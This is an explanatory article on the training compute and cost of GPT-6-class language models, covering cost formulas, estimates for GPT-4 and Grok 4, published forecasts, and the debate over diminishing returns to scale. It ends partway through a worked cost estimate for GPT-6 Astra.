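# The cost and capability of GPT-6-class AI models, and whether returns to scale are diminishing

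## What a GPT-6-class model is and what diminishing returns means

A GPT-6-class model is a large language model of the generation that began when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Large language models are programs that write text and carry out tasks on a computer. Since 2018, OpenAI and its rivals have improved them in large part by making them bigger and using more computation to train them, at a cost that has grown many times over. The debate about diminishing returns to scale is about whether a still larger training run would be worth its price. Much of that debate is confused because people use the same terms to mean different things. "GPT-6" meant a hypothetical, enormous model for years before it was a product, and people use "diminishing returns" for at least four different claims.

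### Training a model and measuring the effort

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Developers train a model in two stages to find good values for these numbers.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has it predict each token from the ones before it. For example, after "The kettle began to", the model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "boil" and 0.2 to "whistle". The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so it is about 1.6 if the text continues with "whistle" and about 0.5 if it continues with "boil". The training software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

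A model's pretraining loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity, is the average of these errors on text it has not seen before. A lower loss is better. A loss of 1.6 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Developers like the measure because they can compute it for any model on any text, but customers don't pay for a lower loss in itself.

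After pretraining, a model can continue a passage but follows instructions poorly. The second stage, post-training, is meant to fix that. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a math problem with a known answer. A grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. During post-training, models also learn to work through a problem at length before answering and to use tools such as a web browser.

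Both stages consist of arithmetic, so the natural measure of a training run is the number of operations it takes. Each operation is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, with 2e25 meaning a 2 followed by 25 zeros. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 1e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so one chip would take more than 600 years to perform 2e25 FLOP. Developers therefore run thousands of chips at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, reports in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* that training Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B took 4e25 FLOP, which 16,000 H100s performed in 72 days.

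"Training compute" normally refers to the FLOP of the final training run, excluding earlier experiments, which can use more compute than the run itself. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a round figure of $200 million for the pretraining of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of early 2025. It puts the company's total spending on R&D compute, meaning experiments and final runs together, at roughly $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. These figures are rough and rest on press projections of OpenAI's budget. Epoch AI also notes that when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is debatable whether the small model's training compute should include the large model's.

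### The GPT numbers and the hundredfold convention

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The transformer is a neural network design from 2017. OpenAI has given whole numbers to six generations so far, with many decimal versions in between. ChatGPT launched in late 2022 on one of these, GPT-3.5. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, half a year before GPT-5. GPT-5.2 followed in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

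Forecasters drew an informal rule from the early GPT models, called the hundredfold convention, in which each whole number stands for about 100 times more training compute than the one before. For example, a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, needs about 100 times the compute. The table below compares the convention, counted from GPT-4, with estimates of the compute OpenAI used.

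| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Training compute by the hundredfold convention (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | about 1e20 | 2e19 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 4e21 | 2e21 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 3e23 | 2e23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2e25 | 2e25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | 2e27 |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | OpenAI's largest run up to then | 2e29 |

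The rule fits tolerably up to GPT-4. The individual steps were roughly 40x, 75x and 67x, so the convention of 100x rounds up. Repeating the two steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would put a "GPT-6" at 1e29 FLOP rather than 2e29. That factor of two matters little at this scale, and less than the fact that the pattern broke with GPT-5.

Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, let alone 100 times as much as GPT-4. According to Epoch, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until about 2024. Researchers then found ways to train models to reason that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. At the old ratio, tripling post-training raises the total from 101 units to 103, while tripling pretraining raises it to 301. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it applied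 the new methods to a smaller model as far as its time, data and experiments allowed. The resulting model beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. That forecast held, as OpenAI said that Astra came out of its largest training run to date, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI did not say at the launch how large the run was. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment but contains no FLOP count.

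There are good reasons to doubt that the run came near 2e29 FLOP. Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if someone was willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Fourfold annual growth from the release of GPT-4 gives about 2.5e27 FLOP by September 2026, which is one step of the convention rather than two, and doesn't reach 2e29 until towards the end of 2029. A developer that kept exactly to the trend would therefore have released a "GPT-6" in 2026 with about an eightieth of the compute that forecasters expected of a model with that name.

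Since September 2026, "GPT-6-class" has had two meanings. In older writing, "GPT-6-class" or "GPT-6-sized" usually refers to a hypothetical training run of about 2e29 FLOP, regardless of what OpenAI might later sell as GPT-6. (Some forecasters used effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so their figures for the model's size differ.) The term now means a frontier model of Astra's generation, including rivals such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models OpenAI compared with Astra at Astra's launch. The hypothetical and real models may differ in size by a factor of dozens, so a price forecast for the hypothetical one could still be right even if the real one is far cheaper.

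OpenAI has already followed Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) describes as attempts to offer flagship-level ability at a fraction of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026, the date of Riley's report *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. The hundredfold convention applies only to whole version numbers, so the step from 6 to 6.2 doesn't indicate the size of a training run.

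### Four claims that share a name

In economics, returns diminish when each additional unit of an input adds less output than the one before. Applied to AI, this is the claim that each equal gain requires multiplying the input. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers a model's loss by a certain amount, lowering it by the same amount again takes another tenfold increase. Returns can therefore diminish even when each generation improves as much as the last, if each one needs several times the compute of the one before.

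Engineers often use the term differently, to mean that gains have fallen below the trend. The trend is given by a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs that predicts pretraining loss from model size, data or compute. The law already assumes that each equal reduction in loss takes a larger increase in these inputs than the last. Returns diminish in the engineers' sense only if a new, larger model has a higher loss than the law predicted, for instance because the developer ran short of good text.

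When people who use the models say that returns are diminishing, they tend to mean that lower loss no longer brings new abilities. Loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given task, so it could in principle keep falling as predicted while the model got no better at proving theorems or repairing software. Only tests of ability can show whether this is happening, and the comparison has to be fair. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks with less compute, but OpenAI had changed both the method and the amount of training, so comparing the two models cannot show what lower loss alone would have done.

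For an investor, diminishing returns means that better models no longer earn back their cost. Whether that is true depends a good deal on which costs are counted. By the rough figures above, the final training run of a model like GPT-4.5 used a few per cent of one year's R&D compute, so a model may earn back the cost of that run many times over and still fall far short of covering the developer's experiments. The developer also has to pay for inference, which is running the finished model to produce answers for customers.

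A hypothetical example shows how much these claims differ. Suppose a developer trains four models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and each model's cost is everything the developer spends on it, including inference.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Hardest task it does reliably | Total cost | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1e24 | 2.4 | 2.4 | answers a factual question | $10 million | $20 million |
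| B | 1e25 | 2.2 | 2.2 | writes a short program | $100 million | $200 million |
| C | 1e26 | 2.0 | 2.0 | repairs a fault in a large program | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| D | 1e27 | 1.8 | 1.8 | builds a large program from a description | $10 billion | $20 billion |

The developer in this example must spend ten times as much to lower the loss by another 0.2. The loss column follows the formula 2.4 − 0.2 × log₁₀(C / 1e24), where C is the training compute. Its slope is inversely proportional to C, so one more FLOP lowers the loss a thousandth as much for model D as for model A. Real scaling laws have a somewhat different shape, but the value of an additional FLOP falls in them too. An economist would call this a plain case of diminishing returns. The other three claims are false throughout the example, because every model reaches the predicted loss, does something its predecessor could not do,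 and brings in twice what it cost.

Changing one entry at a time makes each of them true. If model D had a measured loss of 1.95, the last tenfold increase would have lowered loss by 0.05 instead of the 0.2 the scaling law predicted, though the model might still build large programs and sell well. If its loss were 1.8, as predicted, but it could do nothing beyond repairing faults, the scaling law would still hold but progress in ability would have stalled. And if a competitor offered an equally good model at a third of the price, revenue from D might drop to $6 billion. The developer would then lose $4 billion on a model that met every technical expectation.

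In practice the claims are loosely connected, since customers have less reason to pay more for a model that can do nothing new. But a developer can earn more from existing abilities by supplying them faster or more cheaply, and it can lose money on a model with new abilities if customers won't pay enough to cover the cost of running it.

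## How the cost of a training run is calculated

Estimates of the cost of training GPT-4 range from about $40 million to about $800 million. The estimators mostly agree about what OpenAI did, but they count different costs. Some include only the final training run and others the whole project, and some count the full price of the chips while others count only the cost of using them for the run. The calculation usually starts with the number of hours the chips worked.

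### From FLOP to dollars

Every AI chip has a peak speed, but in a large training run it does much less useful work than that. Chips wait for data from one another, and a fault can force the developer to restart from an earlier point. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that goes into training the model. With it, the rental cost takes two steps:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

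rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

OpenAI used about 2e25 FLOP to train GPT-4 on Nvidia A100 chips, which have a peak of 3.12e14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 35% utilisation, each chip performs about 1.09e14 useful FLOP per second, so the run takes 1.83e11 chip-seconds, or 51 million chip-hours. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the run costs $76 million.

Of the figures in the example, only the chip's peak speed is a published specification. Most of the other figures originate in Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online copy of details that soon leaked from the report, gives about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation, or 54 to 60 million chip-hours. A later SemiAnalysis article gives about 20,000 chips over the same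 period, or 43 to 48 million chip-hours, which would require utilisation of 40% or more to complete the same training. The example uses 51 million chip-hours, which falls between the two ranges.

Dividing 2e25 FLOP by chip speed to recover the chip-hours partly reverses Epoch AI's calculation, because Epoch derived its own estimate of 2.1e25, which it calls "low-precision", from the training hardware and the length of the run. Another way to estimate training compute is from the size of the model, using the common approximation 6 × parameters × tokens. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, and each token passes through two of the model's 16 "experts", blocks of about 111 billion parameters each. That gives 1.7e25 FLOP before adding the parameters that every token uses. The agreement is reassuring,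 but these numbers also come from the same leak, and OpenAI has not confirmed them.

The hourly price is a matter of judgement. The leaked report put the run at $63 million, which works out at a little over $1 per chip-hour. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study from Epoch AI and Stanford University, used higher rates. It priced the 1.16 million A100-hours behind BLOOM, an open model from 2022, at $1.99 million, or $1.71 an hour. The study found that cloud companies would negotiate well below their list prices, so by default it used the rate for a three-year rental contract. At these prices, 51 million chip-hours would cost about $54 million to $87 million.

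The same amount of training gets cheaper as chips improve. GPT-4's training run would take 16 million chip-hours on H100s at the same utilisation, and would cost about $32 million at $2 per chip-hour. By December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre could do 23 runs of that size each month (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

Developers rarely disclose training costs that outsiders could use to check the formula. One exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI estimates from the model's benchmark scores that its training took 3.6e25 FLOP. If Anthropic had used H100s on the terms above, that training would have cost about $58 million, which is consistent with Amodei's figure. But estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so this is a weak test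 of the formula.

### Four amounts that people call the cost

The $76 million is the rental price a cloud company would charge for the chip-hours of the final run, including its electricity costs and profit. Large developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements, so Cottier and colleagues expect public rental prices to overstate what these developers pay.

Their preferred measure is amortised cost, which charges the run for the value its hardware loses while the run is using it, plus electricity. They assume that hardware loses value only because newer chips do more per dollar. The rate they use is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, at which $100 of hardware is worth about $72 a year later. For a run of a few months, the hardware part is approximately

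value per chip at the start × chip-years of training × 0.14 × ln 10

GPT-4 was trained on A100 chips, which sold for $15,000 each in 2020. Adding the rest of the server multiplies that price by 1.66, and adding the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23, for a total of about $30,600 per chip. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it must have started that spring, about 21 months after the first buyers received their A100s. By then, depreciation at a continuous rate of 0.322 a year had reduced the $30,600 to about $17,400. The run used 51 million chip-hours, or about 5,800 chip-years, so the hardware cost was 5,800 × $17,400 × 0.322, or roughly $33 million. Electricity averaged 9% of the total cost across the models studied by Cottier and colleagues, which would bring GPT-4 to about $36 million. Their estimate is $40 million.

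Neither amount includes the cost of experiments or staff. To estimate the development cost, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor of between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence for this factor was limited but consistent. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added at least 14% to the compute of its main run, and the Meta team behind OPT-175B, a 2022 model built to match GPT-3, estimated its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. Applying the factor to GPT-4 raised its amortised hardware cost to $90 million.

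They then added the cost of research staff, using each model's list of contributors, which had 284 names for GPT-4. They assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project and cost $330,000 a year including shares, with wide ranges around both numbers. Across the four models they examined this way, staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost and hardware 47% to 64%. If GPT-4's hardware share was in that range, its development cost between $140 million and $190 million.

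More recent figures suggest that staff now make up a smaller share of the cost. Epoch AI used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of the year. Staff therefore accounted for 25% of combined staff and compute spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, even though the staff figures cover all employees, not just researchers.

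The largest figure is the purchase price of the cluster. At $30,600 per chip, 25,000 A100s cost about $770 million, and Cottier and colleagues estimate $800 million.

| Figure | What it covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final run | Value lost by chips, servers and network during the run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Rental price of the final run | Market price of the chip-hours | $76 million |
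| Development cost | Amortised hardware and electricity for experiments and final run, plus research staff | $140–190 million |
| Purchase price of the cluster | Chips, servers and network, bought new | $800 million |

The purchase price is 20 times the amortised cost because OpenAI could keep using the cluster after the run. The purchase price shows how much capital a developer or its cloud partner has to raise before training can start, but it's a poor measure of what one model cost. It also leaves out the building and its power supply. In a modern one-gigawatt data centre, servers account for only 60% of the total cost of ownership, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The development cost is the best of the four measures for judging whether a model has paid for itself, but it is also the hardest to estimate from outside the company.

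### How fast the cost has grown

There were few public estimates of training costs when Cottier and colleagues published their study in 2024. From Epoch's database of notable AI models, they selected those released between late 2015 and the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release. The first version of the study covered 45 models, whose amortised cost had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Costs calculated from rental prices grew 2.6 times a year and were about twice as high as amortised costs on average. The main growth rate was still 2.4 in a revised version with 41 models.

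From this they forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. GPT-4 cost $40 million in March 2023, and multiplying that by 2.4 each year gives about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027.

Cost estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. In "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models", the 90% range for a model trained on Nvidia-type chips runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, so GPT-4's $40 million could be anything from $12 million to $160 million. Costs are even harder to estimate for models trained on Google's own chips, called TPUs, because Google doesn't sell them and the paper relies on a guess at what they cost to make. It puts Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million, less than GPT-4, although Gemini Ultra used more than twice the compute. The growth rate is more certain because it is driven by growth in training compute, which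 is well documented.

The amortised method could be compared with known costs in only two cases, and both suggest that it underestimates them. BLOOM's final run cost about $1.2 million, judging by the project's grant and the run's share of the project's energy use, against an amortised estimate of $0.8 million. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, against an amortised estimate of $0.7 million. The rental method gave $2 million for BLOOM and $1.5 million for OPT-175B.

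The most expensive run in Epoch AI's table of training costs is now Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours, for a median cost of $490 million at rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. The amortised cost, which is depreciation plus 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, is also $490 million. The purchase price is again far higher. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus cluster, where Grok 4 was trained, held over $7 billion of hardware in June 2025.

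The cost formula can also be used to check such estimates. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP. The H100s would have had to run at about 57% of their 16-bit peak to do that in 246 million chip-hours, which is high compared with GPT-4's 35%. xAI may have run its chips unusually well or done part of the arithmetic at a lower precision, which is faster. Alternatively, the estimate of FLOP or of chip-hours may be wrong, since both rest largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch describes as often vague.

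Grok 4 cost well over the roughly $300 million that the 2024 trend implied for the most expensive run by July 2025. No model in Epoch's cost table has reached $1 billion, but the table can include only models whose training outsiders know something about. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to do the same calculation for GPT-6.

Epoch's current growth rates for training costs also differ. The rate published with its cost table is 2.4 times a year, whereas Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5 times. The faster rate fits Epoch's other recent numbers better. Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, up from fourfold in its earlier work, while chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the growth in compute by the improvement in performance per dollar gives cost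 growth of about 3.4 times a year. The slower rate comes from a longer period and a mixed group of models that includes game-playing and image systems. In a three-year forecast, costs grow 14-fold at the slower rate and 43-fold at the faster one. Training costs grew about threefold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

### How much R&D compute goes to final runs

All of these trends cover only the final run, which is a small part of what developers spend on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence for this, from a comparison of three companies.

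| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The figure for OpenAI comes from an earlier estimate. Press reports put the company's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which would mean that OpenAI incurred $2 billion of research compute costs in 2024. It added this to the $3 billion for training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. The press reports drew on investor documents from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

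Epoch then priced the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced from about the spring of 2024 to the spring of 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion. Epoch has elsewhere used $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining, which is towards the low end of this range. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, final runs would have made up only about a quarter of the $5 billion. The assumption about research compute matters less, since lowering it from $2 billion to $1 billion raises the final runs' share only from about 10% to 12%.

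Total spending is firmer for the Chinese companies, because MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D compute spending before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their spending on final runs is still an estimate. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later and converted the models' FLOP into dollars with the formula above. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining. They assumed much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which chips spend most of their time generating attempts. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values from ranges like these to see how much the result varied.

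MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video generator Hailuo 02, whose final training run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share of 12.3% may be too high because its disclosed R&D spending includes computing services bought from other companies but not the use of its own hardware.

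These shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, either between jobs or after failed ones, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

The final run's share of about 10% is well below the 45% of development compute implied by Cottier and colleagues' median factor of 2.2. Much of the gap must come from what each study counts. Cottier and colleagues estimated the compute that went into one model, whereas the company totals also include basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models. Developers may also have begun to experiment more, but the two studies can't show whether they did.

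Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money is spent finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer from the leaders could match them for a fraction of the cost. That competitor would be expected to spend a larger share of its money on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle whether it holds.

The split also affects what a tenfold larger run would cost. If OpenAI had spent ten times as much on its final runs in 2024 and the same amount on everything else, its R&D compute bill would have risen from $5 billion to about $9.5 billion. If experiments had to grow in proportion, the bill would have been $50 billion. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said developers need such experiments before they commit to a long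 and expensive pretraining run. None of these companies has disclosed how much its experiments must grow when the final run does.

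## What a GPT-6-class model was forecast to cost, and what GPT-6 used

Between 2023 and 2025, forecasts of the cost of a GPT-6-class model ranged from $6 billion to $360 billion. Forecasters could not know what OpenAI would sell as GPT-6, so they estimated the cost of a model of a certain size, but made different assumptions about the size, the chips and which costs to count. OpenAI has since disclosed roughly how many chips it used to train GPT-6. A rough estimate based on that number puts the cost of the final training run at around $1 billion.

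### Forecasts made between 2023 and 2025

In August 2023, Dario Amodei suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model", as Meyer reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (2024). Amodei did not specify an amount of compute. A "$10 billion model" could mean a training run that costs $10 billion or a model trained on a $10 billion cluster, and the second is much easier to reach.

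Epoch AI simply extended a trend. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, told Meyer that the cost of training roughly tripled each year, because compute grew fourfold while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3. Epoch's median projection for the most expensive model reached $140 billion by 2030, excluding researchers' salaries. Dividing by three for each year before 2030 gives about $1.7 billion for 2026 and $64 million for 2023. The 2023 figure is close to the rental price of GPT-4's final run, so the projection seems to track the cost of using chips, not the cost of buying them. Sevilla called the projection "a naive extrapolation", and there are reasons not to trust it for long. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, had warned that on such a trend the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than the US economy produces in a year by around the mid-2030s.

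In February 2024, the writer Scott Alexander estimated on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that GPT-6 would cost $75 billion. He started with costs of $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4, and added $2.5 billion for the unreleased GPT-5, a figure he described as extremely unreliable. Each model in this series costs 25 to 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander chose 30 as a typical multiple and applied it to the GPT-5 figure. A multiple of 25 would have given $62.5 billion, and 100 would have given $250 billion.

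Alexander scaled up electricity use in the same way, from 50 gigawatt-hours for GPT-4 to 45,000 for GPT-6. Over six months, that is a steady 10 gigawatts, or about half the output of the Three Gorges Dam. His figures were for a model a full generation beyond GPT-5, whatever OpenAI chose to call it, and he thought nobody would pay $75 billion if GPT-5 turned out to be only a small improvement.

Both the lowest and the highest price came out of a single online exchange in April 2025. One forecaster had written of companies spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could train a GPT-6-sized model in 2028. Another replied that this was far too little. By the hundredfold convention such a model needs 2e29 FLOP, and the best system a developer could build for it in 2027 would use Rubin Ultra, a generation of chips that Nvidia had announced for that year. The critic estimated that a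 Rubin Ultra rack would perform 1.6e18 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and cost about $12 million, including its share of the data centre. Four months is about 1.04e7 seconds, so at 40% utilisation:

30,000 racks × 1.6e18 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 1.04e7 seconds ≈ 2e29 FLOP

30,000 racks × $12 million = $360 billion

The person who made the original claim replied that the calculation had used a different definition of a generation from his. He defined a generation as a 500-fold increase in effective compute, which includes the gains from better methods, rather than a 100-fold increase in physical compute. On that basis, he expected the GPT-6 run to cost $6 billion in 2028 and a GPT-7 run to cost $130 billion in 2031.

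In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but gave no dollar figure. Its main reason was that developers could not keep scaling up post-training without greatly increasing total compute. By one estimate, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would take it from a hundredth of pretraining compute to an equal amount in eight months. Once the two are equal, tripling post-training compute doubles the total. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips, including those at its new site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch's doubts were that good text for pretraining or suitable tasks for reinforcement learning might run short.

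| Forecast | Size of the model | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | $10 billion in 2025 |
| Alexander, February 2024 | Two full generations beyond GPT-4 | Training, at a constant price per FLOP | $75 billion |
| Epoch projection, April 2024 | Most expensive model of its year | Apparently the use of the hardware | $140 billion by 2030 |
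| Online exchange, April 2025 | 250,000 times GPT-4's effective compute | One training run | $6 billion in 2028 |
| Critic's reply, April 2025 | 2e29 FLOP of physical compute | Purchase of the whole system | $360 billion for a run in 2028 |
| Epoch, September 2025 | More compute than GPT-4.5 | No price given | None |

### Why the prices differ by a factor of 60

The $6 billion and $360 billion figures are for the same year and nominally the same model. Most of the 60-fold gap arises because the first is the cost of a run and the second is the price of the equipment. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues used for GPT-4, hardware loses about a tenth of its value in four months. A developer that bought the $360 billion system and kept it for later work should charge only about $36 billion to this run, plus electricity, which accounts for a factor of ten.

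The remaining factor of six comes from effective compute. If $36 billion pays for 2e29 FLOP, $6 billion pays for about 3.3e28. The $6 billion forecast was for 500 × 500 = 250,000 times GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP, or 5e30 FLOP of effective compute. Better methods would have to supply a further factor of 150, which means improving about 2.7 times a year over the five years from GPT-4's release to 2028. This is a reconstruction, and the forecaster may have assumed other chip prices, but it shows how much the low price depended on future research.

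The critic did not believe that methods improve so quickly at scale. He argued that many apparent savings help only with particular abilities, or depend on a kind of data that later runs out, and he expected efficiency gains of only about 1.5 times a year to hold over many orders of magnitude. Over five years that compounds to a factor of 7.6 instead of 150, so the developer would need 6.6e29 physical FLOP to reach the same effective compute. Using the hardware would then cost about $120 billion instead of $6 billion. Once both sides count the same costs, their remaining disagreement is about how quickly methods improve.

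Alexander's $75 billion lies between these two prices for an unrelated reason. He multiplied cost and compute by the same factor, which assumes that a FLOP would cost as much for GPT-6 as it had for GPT-4. Multiplying GPT-4's compute by 30 twice gives about 1.8e28 FLOP, less than a tenth of the critic's figure. The Rubin Ultra equipment for that much compute would cost about $32 billion, of which about $3 billion would be chargeable to the run. Alexander's electricity figure of 45,000 gigawatt-hours likewise implies far more energy per FLOP than the critic's hardware would use. The critic's 30,000 racks, at 600 kilowatts each, would draw 18 gigawatts and use about 52,000 gigawatt-hours in four months, for eleven times as much computation.

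### What OpenAI and Nvidia have disclosed

OpenAI told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it had used more than 100,000 GPUs (AI chips) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios. At the same briefing, OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said the company had used that many for pretraining for the first time, as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already given Ben Thompson the figure in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), recorded before the launch. Brockman called the training run "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

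A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100, and NVLink72 is a rack that connects 72 of them. PC Gamer took Huang to mean 100,000 racks, while Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, took him to mean 100,000 GPUs. Revell must be right, because 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million chips. In July 2025, OpenAI expected all the Stargate capacity it then had under development, over 5 gigawatts, to run about 2 million.

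At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,390 racks. Each rack draws 120 to 130 kilowatts, so together they draw roughly 175 megawatts before cooling, about a sixtieth of what Alexander expected. That is still more than some people in the industry had thought possible at one site. In March 2024 Kyle Corbitt, a former Google engineer, passed on a complaint from a Microsoft engineer working on what he called the GPT-6 training cluster. The engineer said Microsoft could not put more than 100,000 H100s in a single state without bringing down the power grid. OpenAI has now trained on at least that many chips in one state, and Blackwell chips draw more power than H100s.

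The length of the run is not public. Alan Thompson (2026), in *GPT 6*, a page that tracks OpenAI's models, gives unofficial dates of about January 2026 for the start of training and about July for the end of pretraining, with reinforcement learning still under way in August. One piece of evidence is that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 March that the company was training a model in Abilene that he hoped would be the best in the world. Thompson thinks Altman was probably talking about GPT-6. But Thompson's timeline also has OpenAI finishing GPT-5.5 that month, so Altman may have meant that model.

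Two other disclosures make the run's compute harder to measure. OpenAI said that earlier models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, and the compute those models used would not normally be counted in the total for Astra's final run. Brockman also said that much of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, but he didn't say what share, and it isn't clear whether he meant the final run or the whole project.

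### An illustration of GPT-6's cost

OpenAI has disclosed a lower bound for the number of chips but no other input to the cost formula, so the calculation below is only an illustration. It assumes that 100,000 Blackwell chips ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Each chip performs about 2.5e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision.

100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 216 million chip-hours

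216 million chip-hours × $3 ≈ $650 million

100,000 chips × 2.5e15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8e6 seconds ≈ 8e26 FLOP

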